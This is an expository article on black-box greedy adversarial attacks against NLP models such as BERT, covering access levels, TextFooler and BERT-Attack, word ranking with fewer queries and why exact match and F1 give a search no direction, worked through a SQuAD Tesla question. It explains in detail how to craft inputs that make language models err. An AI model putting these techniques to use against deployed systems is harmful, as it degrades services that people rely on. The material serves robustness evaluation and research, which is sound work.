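# Black-box greedy search for adversarial text, and why it needs a loss where exact match and F1 are flat

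## What the searcher can see and how answers are scored

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer for a human reader. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea from work on spam filters in 2004 to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs against neural networks by following gradients, the rates at which a model's error changes as its input changes. This method suits images well because a pixel can shift by an amount too small to see, but it suits text poorly because a word either changes or stays the same. A common attack on text is therefore a greedy search, which tries small word changes and keeps whichever most worsens a score computed from the model's output. The choice of score depends on how much the model returns and how the task grades an answer.

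The example throughout is a question about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla, used in Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. In the paragraph, two of Tesla's uncles raise the money in January 1880 for him to "leave Gospić for Prague where he was to study". He arrives too late to enrol at Charles-Ferdinand University, knows neither Greek nor Czech, both of which are required, and sits in on lectures without receiving grades. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague". All probabilities given for this question from here on are invented for illustration.

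### Which edits count

If a searcher replaces "move" with "relocate" in the question, the right answer is still Prague, so a model that now gives another city has made a mistake. But if the searcher replaces 1880 with 1881, a model would be right to stop answering "Prague", because Tesla moved to Budapest that year, according to the full *Nikola Tesla* article in SQuAD.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask three things of an altered text besides fooling the model: people should give it the same label as before, it should mean the same, and it should read as natural, grammatical language. Their formal definition is shorter. For a model $F$ and an original text $X$, an altered text $X_{adv}$ is a valid adversarial example if

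$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the searcher will accept. A program can check both conditions, but Sim is only a stand-in for a human reader. One trouble with such stand-ins is that software often measures closeness of meaning by how near two words lie in an embedding space, a numerical map in which words with similar uses sit together. As Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out, near neighbours on such a map include opposites such as "east" and "west".

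Jia and Liang add a sentence to the paragraph without trying to preserve its meaning. They require only that a human would still judge the original answer correct. For example, adding "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" changes what the Tesla paragraph says, but the answer to the question is still Prague. If the added sentence makes a model answer wrongly, Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability, because the model is insensitive to a difference that matters. An error caused by "relocate" shows the opposite weakness, oversensitivity to a difference that does not matter. Both kinds of input are adversarial examples, and word substitution is mostly used to look for the second.

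### Three levels of access

A searcher with the most access possible has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. A single backward pass then estimates, for every word at once, how much changing it would hurt the model's performance. Roth and colleagues note that this estimate treats the model's error as nearly linear around the current input, which is probably false in most cases, although searches that rely on it usually succeed anyway.

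With score access, the searcher cannot see the model's weights. It can send the model a text and get back an answer, with scores for how strongly the model favoured that answer. Each such call is a query. To learn what an edit does, the searcher has to make the edit and query the model again, then compare the scores. For example, the probability of "Prague" might fall from 0.72 to 0.64.

With label-only access, the searcher sees only the model's answer. If the model still replies "Prague" after an edit, the searcher knows that the edit failed but not whether it nearly worked. *TextDecepter* (2020) presents an attack for this setting, which it calls "hard label", and argues that the setting deserves attention because a system's owner can easily hide the confidence scores. Without scores or gradients, even finding out which words matter is difficult.

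The difference between the last two levels affects which models an attack can be run on. Jia and Liang built one attack that needs only the model's answers and another, AddAny, that needs a probability for each possible answer. They ran the first on sixteen published models but AddAny on only four of them, because not all of the other twelve exposed those probabilities.

Names for these levels vary. Nearly everyone calls the first level white-box. NIST groups the other two as black-box attacks, which it divides into score-based and decision-based. Jin and colleagues also describe their attack, TextFooler, as black-box, although it reads the model's confidence scores at every step. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, reserve "black-box" for attacks that see only final predictions. They call score access "grey-box" and put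 TextFooler in that category. NIST uses "gray-box" to mean partial knowledge of the system, such as its architecture without its parameters. Two attacks described as black-box may therefore have used quite different amounts of information about the model. Below, "black-box" covers any search that sends inputs and reads outputs without seeing weights or gradients, and "label-only" refers to searches that see only final predictions.

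### Logits, probabilities and loss

The scores themselves begin as logits, the raw numbers a model gives to its possible outputs. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. The softmax function turns a set of logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between three answers to the Tesla question, with a logit of 2 for "Prague", 1 for "Gospić" and 0 for "Budapest". The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

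The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Here the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.665, so the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the correct answer. It rises to 0.69 at a probability of one half, 2.30 at one in ten and 4.61 at one in a hundred, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the loss, so a searcher who wants the model to be wrong, no matter which wrong answer it gives, tries to raise it.

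Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. So a searcher who receives probabilities instead of logits loses only that shared amount and can still compute the loss exactly.

### Pointing at an answer and writing one

Question-answering models come in two main kinds, and the probability of "Prague" means something slightly different in each.

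An extractive model copies its answer out of the passage. It writes nothing, and only picks the position where the answer starts and the position where it ends. The standard recipe is in *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the widely used language model of that name. The model first turns each token of the passage (a word or a piece of one) into a vector $T_i$. Training on question answering then adds two more vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. The probability that the answer starts at position $i$ is a softmax over all positions in the passage,

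$$P_{start}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}},$$

and the same formula with $E$ in place of $S$ gives the probability of each end. A span from $i$ to $j$ has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same rule as one score for the start plus one for the end.

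*Neural Arabic Question Answering* (2019) scores a span by multiplying its start and end probabilities instead of adding their logits, and lets the end lie at most 15 positions after the start. Apart from that cap, the two rules pick the same span, because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the two logits minus an amount that is the same for every span in the passage.

In training, BERT maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct start and the correct end. The loss on one question is therefore

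$$L = -\ln P_{start}(i^*) - \ln P_{end}(j^*),$$

where $i^*$ and $j^*$ mark the correct span. If "Prague" is a single token, its start and end are the same position. With a start probability of 0.8 and an end probability of 0.9, the product is 0.72 and the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. The two softmaxes know nothing of each other, so a little of the product's total probability always falls on impossible spans that end before they begin. The model discards those only when it chooses its answer.

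Some datasets contain questions that the passage cannot answer. For these, BERT includes a marker at the front of the input in both softmaxes to represent "no answer". It gives an answer only if the best real span's score exceeds the marker's score by a set threshold. An attack can therefore succeed by making the model return "no answer" to a question it used to get right.

A generative model, the kind behind today's chatbots, writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, given the passage, the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a complete answer $a_1, \dots, a_m$ to an input $x$ is the product of the steps, and so the loss is a sum:

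$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the vocabulary splits "Prague" into "Pra" and "gue", with a probability of 0.6 for the first piece and 0.95 for the second given the first. The word then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and a loss of 0.51 + 0.05 = 0.56. The full answer also includes the token that ends the text. Without that token, the probability of 0.57 covers every reply that begins with "Prague", including "Prague or perhaps Vienna".

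An extractive model spreads its probability over positions in one short passage, whereas a generative model spreads it over every string it could write. "Prague", "the city of Prague" and "He moved to Prague" each have their own probability, so a low probability for "Prague" may mean only that the model is more likely to answer in a full sentence.

### Exact match and F1

Models are trained with a loss, but researchers mostly grade their answers with two other numbers, exact match and F1. The usual definitions of both come from *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which also contains the Tesla question. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and marked each answer as a stretch of the passage. For the development and test questions, at least two more people also marked an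 answer, so each of those questions has several reference answers. The Tesla question has three, all "Prague".

The official scoring script for the first version of SQuAD normalises the predicted and reference answers before comparing them. It converts them to lower case and removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. For one question on SQuAD's *Warsaw* page, annotators gave both "The Saxon Garden" and "Saxon Garden" as the answer, which are identical after normalisation.

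Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the predicted answer equals any one of the reference answers, and otherwise 0.

F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and counts the words that the two share. Precision is the shared count divided by the number of words in the prediction, recall is the shared count divided by the number in the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

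$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

One question about Warsaw is which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre", and the reference answer is "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre". If a model predicts "Bogusławski Theatre", both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. They are two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while EM is 0.

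When a question has several references, the script scores the prediction against each and keeps the highest score. Another question on the Tesla paragraph is "When did Tesla go to Prague?", for which one annotator marked "1880" and two marked "In January 1880". A model that answers "January 1880" gets an F1 of 0.67 against the shorter reference and 0.8 against the longer, so its F1 is 0.8. Its EM is 0, even though the answer is correct. Human answers also lose points for wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one annotator's answers against the others', human performance on the test set was 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches were over inessential words, as between "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreements.

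This makes an attack's success less clear-cut in question answering than in classification, where an attack succeeds as soon as the label changes. A predicted span can lose a word and still be right. In *RobustQA*, Boreshban, Mirbostani and colleagues (2023) adapted several classification attacks to question answering, so they needed a success test, the condition that decides whether an answer counts as wrong and the search may stop. In their version of TextFooler, an edit succeeds when it cuts F1 by more than 90% of its original value. Until then, the attack chooses between edits using a separate search score, based on the model's start and end probabilities. Jia and Liang had made a similar choice for AddAny because, they wrote, the F1 of the model's top answer is "piecewise constant and therefore harder to optimize".

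## How greedy word-level search works without gradients

The search score is only one piece of an attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that assembles attacks on language models from four parts:

- a goal function, which decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded (the success test);
- a transformation, which produces edited versions of the text, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym or deleting a letter;
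- a set of constraints, which throws out edited versions that break a rule, such as a cap on the share of words changed;
- a search method, which picks the edited versions to send to the model and the ones to build on.

For the Tesla question, the goal is to make the model give any answer other than "Prague". The transformation replaces a word of the question with one from a list, and the constraints keep only replacements that leave "Prague" correct. Any search method can then choose among the remaining replacements. Morris and colleagues sorted seven published attacks by their parts and found that four of them (DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler and BAE) use the same greedy search, which ranks the words first. But DeepWordBug and TextBugger misspell words, while TextFooler and BAE replace them.

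Attacks need a search method because nobody can try every combination of edits. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, then each word has $T+1$ options, counting the option of leaving it alone. One of the resulting texts is the original, so the number of altered texts is

$$(T+1)^W - 1,$$

as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method*. The Tesla question has eight words, so three substitutes for each would give 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 altered questions. A film review of 215 words with 50 substitutes for each has about 10³⁶⁷ altered versions.

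### Trial edits instead of a gradient

Without gradients, the searcher measures the effect of an edit by subtraction:

$$\Delta = s(x') - s(x),$$

where $s$ is the search score, $x$ the current text and $x'$ the edited one.

Some attacks on images estimate a gradient from differences like this. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains that the searcher raises one pixel's value by a small amount $\mu$, then lowers it by the same amount from the original value, and divides the difference between the two outputs by $2\mu$. This approximates the slope for that pixel, and doing it for all $m$ pixels takes $2m$ queries. A word can't be changed by a small amount, but a greedy search doesn't need a slope. It only has to choose between edits, and $\Delta$ is the exact effect of an edit the searcher could make. But $\Delta$ gives no information about any other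 edit, so each one takes another query.

Berger and colleagues tried to estimate a search direction for text. Their algorithm replaces a word with several of its neighbours in an embedding space and records how much each one changes the score. It combines those changes into a step through the space, then moves to the nearest real word. With tight limits on the substitutes, the algorithm fooled BERT on 20.4% of film reviews, compared with 20.6% for an ordinary greedy search. With no limits, the success rates were 97.9% and 100%. The estimated direction helped slightly on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, with a success rate of 21.2% compared with 19.9%.

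The ordinary method in that comparison was full greedy search. In the version Yoo and colleagues tested, the search score is one minus the probability of the correct label. Each round tries every allowed substitute for every word not yet changed and keeps the single edit with the highest score. If the model is now wrong, the search stops. Otherwise the next round starts from the edited text, and the search fails once no edits remain. Their pseudocode applies the best edit of each round even if it doesn't improve the score.

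The first round takes up to $W \times T$ queries and there can be up to $W$ rounds, so the total grows with $W^2T$. Doubling the length of a text can quadruple the number of queries. Ranked greedy search needs fewer. It first ranks the words by importance, using $W$ queries to score the text with each word deleted or masked. It then visits the words in that order, trying up to $T$ substitutes for each and keeping the best. This takes at most about $W + WT$ queries, which grows in proportion to the length. However, the search fixes the order before making any edits and does not update it when the edits change which words matter.

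### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is a ranked greedy attack on text classifiers. It deletes each word in turn and queries the model on what is left. Let $p$ be the model's score for the correct label on the full text, and $p_{-i}$ its score for that label once the $i$-th word is gone. If the deletion makes the model switch to a wrong label, let $q$ and $q_{-i}$ be the same two scores for that wrong label. Jin and colleagues then define the importance of the word as

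$$I_i = \begin{cases} p - p_{-i} & \text{if the model keeps the correct label,} \\ (p - p_{-i}) + (q_{-i} - q) & \text{if it switches to the wrong one.} \end{cases}$$

The first line measures how much the correct label's probability falls when a word is deleted. The second line applies when the deletion alone makes the model predict a wrong label, and it adds the rise in that label's probability. Suppose deleting a word lowers the correct label from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises another label from 0.05 to 0.60. The word's importance is then 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. This is higher than the importance of any word whose deletion doesn't change the predicted label, because a fall in one probability can't exceed 1.

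TextFooler next removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. It then works down the list. For each word, it

1. collects up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding space designed for finding synonyms, all with a cosine similarity to the original word of at least 0.7;
2. keeps those with the same part of speech;
3. puts each one into the text and keeps it only if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, rates the result as close enough in meaning;
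4. queries the target model on every version that survives.

Only the last step uses queries, because the filters do not involve the target model. Jin and colleagues describe the third step as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares against the text as edited so far, which would let small shifts in meaning add up.

If any substitute changes the model's label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text closest in meaning to the original, and stops. If none does, it takes the substitute that most lowers the correct label's score, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the list of words runs out. In one successful attack that Jin and colleagues print, a film review complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler changed these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", and an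 LSTM, an older type of neural network, gave the review the opposite label.

### Searching for an error on the Tesla question

The same procedure works on a question-answering model if the searcher uses the probability of "Prague" as the search score and tries to lower it. The searcher edits only the question and skips the function words "what", "did", "to" and "in" to save queries. It has three substitutes for "move" and two for "city", but none for "Tesla" or "1880", because changing either could change the right answer.

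| Query | Question sent to the model | Probability of "Prague" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.90 |
| 2 | "move" deleted | 0.71 |
| 3 | "city" deleted | 0.82 |
| 4 | "Tesla" deleted | 0.86 |
| 5 | "1880" deleted | 0.88 |
| 6 | "move" → "go" | 0.75 |
| 7 | "move" → "relocate" | 0.64 |
| 8 | "move" → "shift" | 0.58 |
| 9 | "shift" kept, "city" → "town" | 0.47 |
| 10 | "shift" kept, "city" → "metropolis" | 0.41 |

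Deleting "move" lowers the probability of "Prague" by 0.19, more than any other deletion, so the search starts there. Of the three substitutes for "move", "shift" lowers that probability the most, so the search keeps it. "City" is next in the ranking. With "town" in its place, the model still answers "Prague", but with "metropolis", "Gospić" has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for "Prague". The search stops with "What metropolis did Tesla shift to in 1880?", and the correct answer is still Prague.

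The search has used ten queries. TextFooler as published would have used fourteen, because it scores the stop words before discarding them. Nine of the ten replies were "Prague". EM depends only on the answer, so it would have stayed at 1 until the last query.

Deleting a word gives only a rough idea of what replacing it will do. The probability was 0.71 with "move" deleted, 0.75 with "go" in its place, and 0.58 with "shift". *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) objects that deletion also changes the meaning of the text, so it is unclear what the change in confidence measures. "What city did Tesla to in 1880?" is ungrammatical, and a model's confidence might drop for that reason alone.

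Full greedy search would have taken fewer queries in this case, eight in total: one for the original, five for the single edits and two more for "city" once "shift" was in place. It would have reached the same final question, as long as neither edit to "city" alone brought the probability below 0.58. Ranking saves queries when a text has many words with many substitutes, but here only two words had any.

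### Substitutes from a language model

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two stages of ranking and replacing but changes how each one works. To rank the words, it swaps each one for a mask symbol instead of deleting it, so the other words keep their positions, and measures how far the correct label's logit falls. This ranking may differ from one based on probabilities, because an equal drop in all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attack then tries to replace only a set percentage of the most important words.

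BERT-Attack finds substitutes with a second copy of BERT, one still trained to fill in missing words. It leaves each word visible and takes the model's most likely predictions at that position, which tend to be closer to the original than predictions for a masked word. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" would fit just as well. One pass through this second model yields candidates for every position in the text, without querying the target.

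Its candidates suit the context better than neighbours from a fixed embedding space, but a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because the language model does not distinguish them from synonyms. In the Tesla question, "country" would fit in place of "city" but would make "Prague" the wrong answer.

Both attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of the classifiers of their time. Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT model with 110 million parameters, and Li, Ma and colleagues attacked BERT models trained for the same tasks. Each attack ran on 1,000 test examples per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the two entailment datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, it covers attacks on the second sentence of each pair.

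| Dataset | Average words | BERT before attack | After TextFooler | Queries | After BERT-Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 4,403 | 15.5 | 1,558 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 1,134 | 11.4 | 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 827 | 5.1 | 273 |
| AG News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 357 | 10.6 | 213 |
| MR film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 166 | – | – |
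| SNLI | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 60 | 7.4 | 16 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 78 | 7.9 | 19 |

TextFooler changed between 6% of the words (on IMDB) and 22% (on AG News). BERT-Attack usually needed fewer edits and fewer queries. On fake news, it changed 1.1% of the words, compared with TextFooler's 11.7%. TextFooler did better on SNLI but used nearly four times as many queries. These results date from 2019 and 2020 and come from small models trained for a single task, but later attacks on much larger models still use the same search procedure.

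### When the greedy choice is nearly the best

A greedy search takes the best next edit without considering what it rules out. How much this costs depends on how the edits combine. The favourable case is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Let $f(A)$ be the search score after a set of edits $A$. Then $f$ is submodular if, for any set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$ and any edit $e$ outside $B$,

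$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B).$$

In words, an edit never helps more after other edits than it would have helped before them.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to attacks on text. It proved that finding the best set of at most $m$ edits is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But if $f$ is submodular and extra edits never lower it, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. For example, if the best five edits would raise the score by 0.80, greedy search with five edits would raise it by at least 0.50, which may or may not be enough to change the answer.

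The theorem also assumes a slightly better search than the usual one. Lei and colleagues define $f$ of a set of positions in the text as the score of the best combination of substitutes at those positions. An ordinary greedy search may miss that combination because it doesn't revisit the substitutes it chose earlier.

They proved that two kinds of network satisfy the condition, both much simpler than a working language model. One is a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of words, without its softmax layer. Its windows must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and the attack may use only substitutes that push each filter in the harmful direction. The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, with a single number as its memory. Its weights on that memory and on the output must be positive, and its activation function must rise more and more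 slowly as its input grows. BERT does not meet either set of requirements.

Greedy search can miss a better combination of edits when edits reinforce one another. Suppose that "relocate" and "metropolis" together would have lowered the probability of "Prague" to 0.30. The search never tests this pair, because it chose "shift" (0.58) over "relocate" (0.64) before it tried replacing "city". After "relocate", "metropolis" lowers the probability by 0.34. On its own it could have lowered the probability by at most 0.32, if "shift" really was the best first edit, so the returns grow instead of diminishing. The search still succeeds on the Tesla question, but it would have failed if the model's answer changed only when the probability of "Prague" fell below 0.35.

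In real models, too, one substitution can make another more effective. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe an attack on a film review that tries to raise the probability BERT gives to the label "negative". Substituting the word "get" added 2.9 millionths to that probability on its own, but 4.8 millionths once "cinema" was also in the text. They then tested 100 inputs from each of three datasets, each with a different model, and found diminishing returns throughout in only one of the 300.

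Any violation, however small, fails the test. In the "cinema" example all the probabilities are around 0.00003, and an interaction of that size would hardly matter to an attack. So the count shows that the 63% guarantee almost never applies, but it doesn't measure how much greedy search loses in practice.

Liu and colleagues replaced TextFooler's search with one that can also undo or exchange earlier edits. Success against BERT on film reviews rose from 78.6% to 92.9%, while the average number of queries rose from 128 to 614. Revising edits doesn't account for all of this gain, because the new search also compares every word at each step instead of following a fixed ranking. But full greedy search, which cannot revise its edits, consistently succeeded less often than the new search in their tests.

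Lei and colleagues instead tried substitutes for up to five words jointly. Against a convolutional network that sorted real news from fake, this raised the success rate from 28.4% to 45.4%. They used gradients to choose the words, so the method is not black-box, and interactions between words may not explain the whole improvement. Their network had dropout switched on, which randomly disables some of its units, and they suggest that this noise could hide the effect of a single word. A greedy search has the same problem whenever its score varies between queries.

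### Greedy search against the alternatives

Most papers that introduced a new search also introduced new substitutes or looser constraints, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran several searches on identical sets of allowed edits. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on three datasets. They took substitutes from an embedding space, the dictionary-like database WordNet, and HowNet, which describes words by their basic units of meaning. No search could change the same word twice.

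Besides full and ranked greedy search, they tested three methods that keep several candidate texts at once. Beam search works like full greedy search but carries the best $b$ texts into the next round instead of one. With $b = 2$, it would have kept "relocate" alongside "shift". The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 altered texts, changes them at random and combines the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation also uses 60 texts, but mixes each one with the best version of itself so far and with the best text in the population.

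The table shows results for BERT with substitutes from WordNet. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Yelp reviews | MR film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 63.2% / 1,480 | 59.4% / 69 | 49.6% / 19 |
| Ranked greedy (deletion) | 54.3% / 238 | 54.0% / 40 | 46.7% / 30 |
| Random word order | 53.9% / 118 | 53.4% / 24 | 46.2% / 11 |
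| Beam, $b = 8$ | 67.3% / 9,674 | 65.8% / 303 | 52.6% / 49 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% / 8,257 | 65.6% / 1,063 | 52.2% / 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% / 28,971 | 65.4% / 2,078 | 51.9% / 975 |

On the long Yelp reviews, ranked greedy search achieved 86% of full greedy search's success rate with about a sixth of the queries. Beam search's success rate was only four points higher than full greedy search's, and it used more than six times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues take results like these as a hint that the problem may be approximately submodular for models such as BERT. This is compatible with only one case in 300 passing the strict test, since greedy search can still find good solutions when returns fail to diminish in some places. Particle swarm optimisation raised the success rate on Yelp by another eight points, so beam search had missed some errors, but it needed nearly 29,000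 queries per success, more than most searchers could make.

On SNLI, where the texts are short, full greedy search needed fewer queries than ranked greedy search and succeeded more often. This is because, as in the Tesla example, the ranking uses more queries than it saves when there are few substitutes to test.

Random word order lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point in these benchmark results, but it weakened the attack far more in an earlier experiment by Jin and colleagues. When they replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. The difference is probably because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, whereas the benchmark's random search could continue until it had visited every word. A poor order then leads mainly to extra edits. On Yelp, random search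 changed 11.2% of the words in its successful attacks, compared with 9.4% for ranked greedy search and 4.8% for full greedy search. Order can still affect success, because each edit changes the text on which the next one acts. With HowNet's substitutes on Yelp, random order succeeded on 72.3% of reviews and ranked greedy search on 91.9%.

The set of available substitutes mattered more than the search method. Full greedy search fooled BERT on 39.5% of Yelp reviews with the embedding space, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. Berger and colleagues argue that the embedding-based tests are too restrictive to compare searches. That embedding space contains 65,713 words, and at the required similarity of 0.9 the average word has 0.72 neighbours, so a search has few replacements to choose from.

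A search that chose words and substitutes at random still relied on the score, keeping only the edits that improved it as it went over the text repeatedly. On film reviews, it succeeded 17.3% of the time with 15 queries, while ranked greedy search succeeded 17.0% of the time with 30. Without any constraints, it succeeded 98.7% of the time with 16 queries, compared with 100% for full greedy search with 1,112. When almost every search succeeds, the better ones are those that change less of the text, and here the random search changed 37.5% of the words while full greedy search changed 9.2%.

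### Ranking words with fewer queries

On long texts, just ranking the words takes many queries. A 215-word review needs more than 200 before the search replaces a single word. Several methods try to find the important words with fewer queries.

Maheshwary and colleagues rank words partly with a separate model, trained on other data, which rates all the words in one pass without querying the target. They multiply this rating by an estimate of how much damage a word's substitutes can do. To save queries, they group substitutes that produce nearly identical sentences and test only one sentence from each group. They report 75% fewer queries on average, but this figure includes comparisons with genetic and particle swarm searches, which need many queries. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, their method averaged 750 queries, a third fewer than TextFooler's 1,130, with a success rate of 98.4% compared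 with TextFooler's 98.8%.

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) finds important words by halving the text. The method queries the model once without the first half and once without the second, then continues with the half whose removal lowered the model's score more. Narrowing an $n$-word text to a single word takes about $\log_2 n$ splits, or $2\log_2 n$ queries. For the eight-word Tesla question, this means six queries instead of eight. For IMDB reviews, the average was 17 queries, compared with 231 for deleting every word in turn. The method stores the scores of the segments it has already tested, so later words take fewer queries, and finding ten words took 57.

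Halving can miss the most influential word when the other half contains several moderately influential ones. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word that ranked first under one-by-one deletion was not among the first ten that BinarySelect found. The attacks were weaker as a result. With at most 15 words changed per text, BinarySelect reduced the average number of queries against BERT on IMDB from 317 to 173, but left the model with 70.0% accuracy instead of 54.4%. The trade-off was better on Yelp, where queries fell from 222 to 150 and accuracy under attack was 52.6% instead of 47.2%. On AG News, where texts are short, BinarySelect saved no queries.

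The saving also disappears when an attack has to change many words. BinarySelect then tests most of the words individually, as well as the segments containing them, and in the worst case uses nearly twice as many queries as one-by-one deletion. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compares the two methods with no limit on the number of changed words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, BinarySelect needed 484 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for one-by-one deletion.

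Their own method, Hybrid Select, splits the text until a piece is a tenth of the original length, then deletes that piece's words one at a time. One variant makes its first split at sentence boundaries. In the same test, this variant used 362 queries, 15% fewer than deletion. It succeeded on 98% of reviews and changed 9% of the words, compared with 99% and 7% for deletion.

The benefit varies considerably between models. On IMDB, the basic Hybrid Select cut the average number of queries for GPT-2 from 593 to 475 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. For Llama 3, the largest family of models in the study, it made almost no difference (427 queries compared with 430), and the sentence-based variant needed more queries than plain deletion. On Yelp, no version of Hybrid Select beat plain deletion for GPT-2.

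## Why exact match and F1 give the search no direction

A question-answering model scores many possible answers but returns only one, and EM and F1 depend on that one alone. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $a$ for input $x$, let $a^*$ be the correct answer, and let

$$g(x) = p(a^* \mid x) - \max_{a \neq a^*} p(a \mid x)$$

be the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival. EM is 1 while $g(x)$ is positive and 0 once it is negative, whatever the size of the lead. In the successful search on the Tesla question, it would have dropped only at the last query, when "Gospić" took the lead. As long as the correct answer has a probability above one half, no other answer can overtake it, so EM cannot change at all.

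Exact match and F1 are constant across all inputs that get the same answer from the model. An edit that doesn't change the answer therefore leaves both metrics unchanged ($\Delta = 0$), however much it changes the probabilities. This is why Jia and Liang called the F1 of the top answer piecewise constant.

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) give the same warning specifically about greedy search in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*. Their attack, Morpheus, changes the inflections of nouns, verbs and adjectives (for example, "return" to "returned") and keeps the form that most raises the model's loss. When the loss is unavailable, they allow a task's own metric to replace it, but not exact match or F1 in extractive question answering, because these "tend to be 1 for most candidates but drop drastically for specific ones".

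### The Tesla question with exact match as the search score

Suppose the searcher repeats the ranked greedy search on the Tesla question with EM in place of the probability of "Prague". Deleting "move" lowers that probability by 0.19 and deleting "1880" lowers it by 0.02, but the model answers "Prague" both times. EM is 1 after each of the four deletions, so all four words have an importance of zero and the search can't rank them. The five single substitutions also leave EM at 1, so "shift", which brought the probability down to 0.58, gets the same score as "go", which left it at 0.75.

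The search is on a plateau, where every available edit gets the same search score, so the scores give no reason to prefer one edit over another. At a local optimum, every available edit makes the score worse, but the scores still rank the edits. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018), a study of evolutionary search, treats the two as separate difficulties and notes that theorists have far fewer tools for analysing plateaus.

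The result then depends on how the program breaks ties. Suppose this time that only one of the six possible pairs, "shift" with "metropolis", changes the answer, and that the program keeps tied words in their original order, so it visits "city" before "move".

| Rule for ties | Kept in place of "city" | Tested next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first substitute listed | "town" | "town" with each substitute for "move" | Fails |
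| Take the last substitute listed | "metropolis" | "metropolis" with each substitute for "move" | Succeeds at "shift" |
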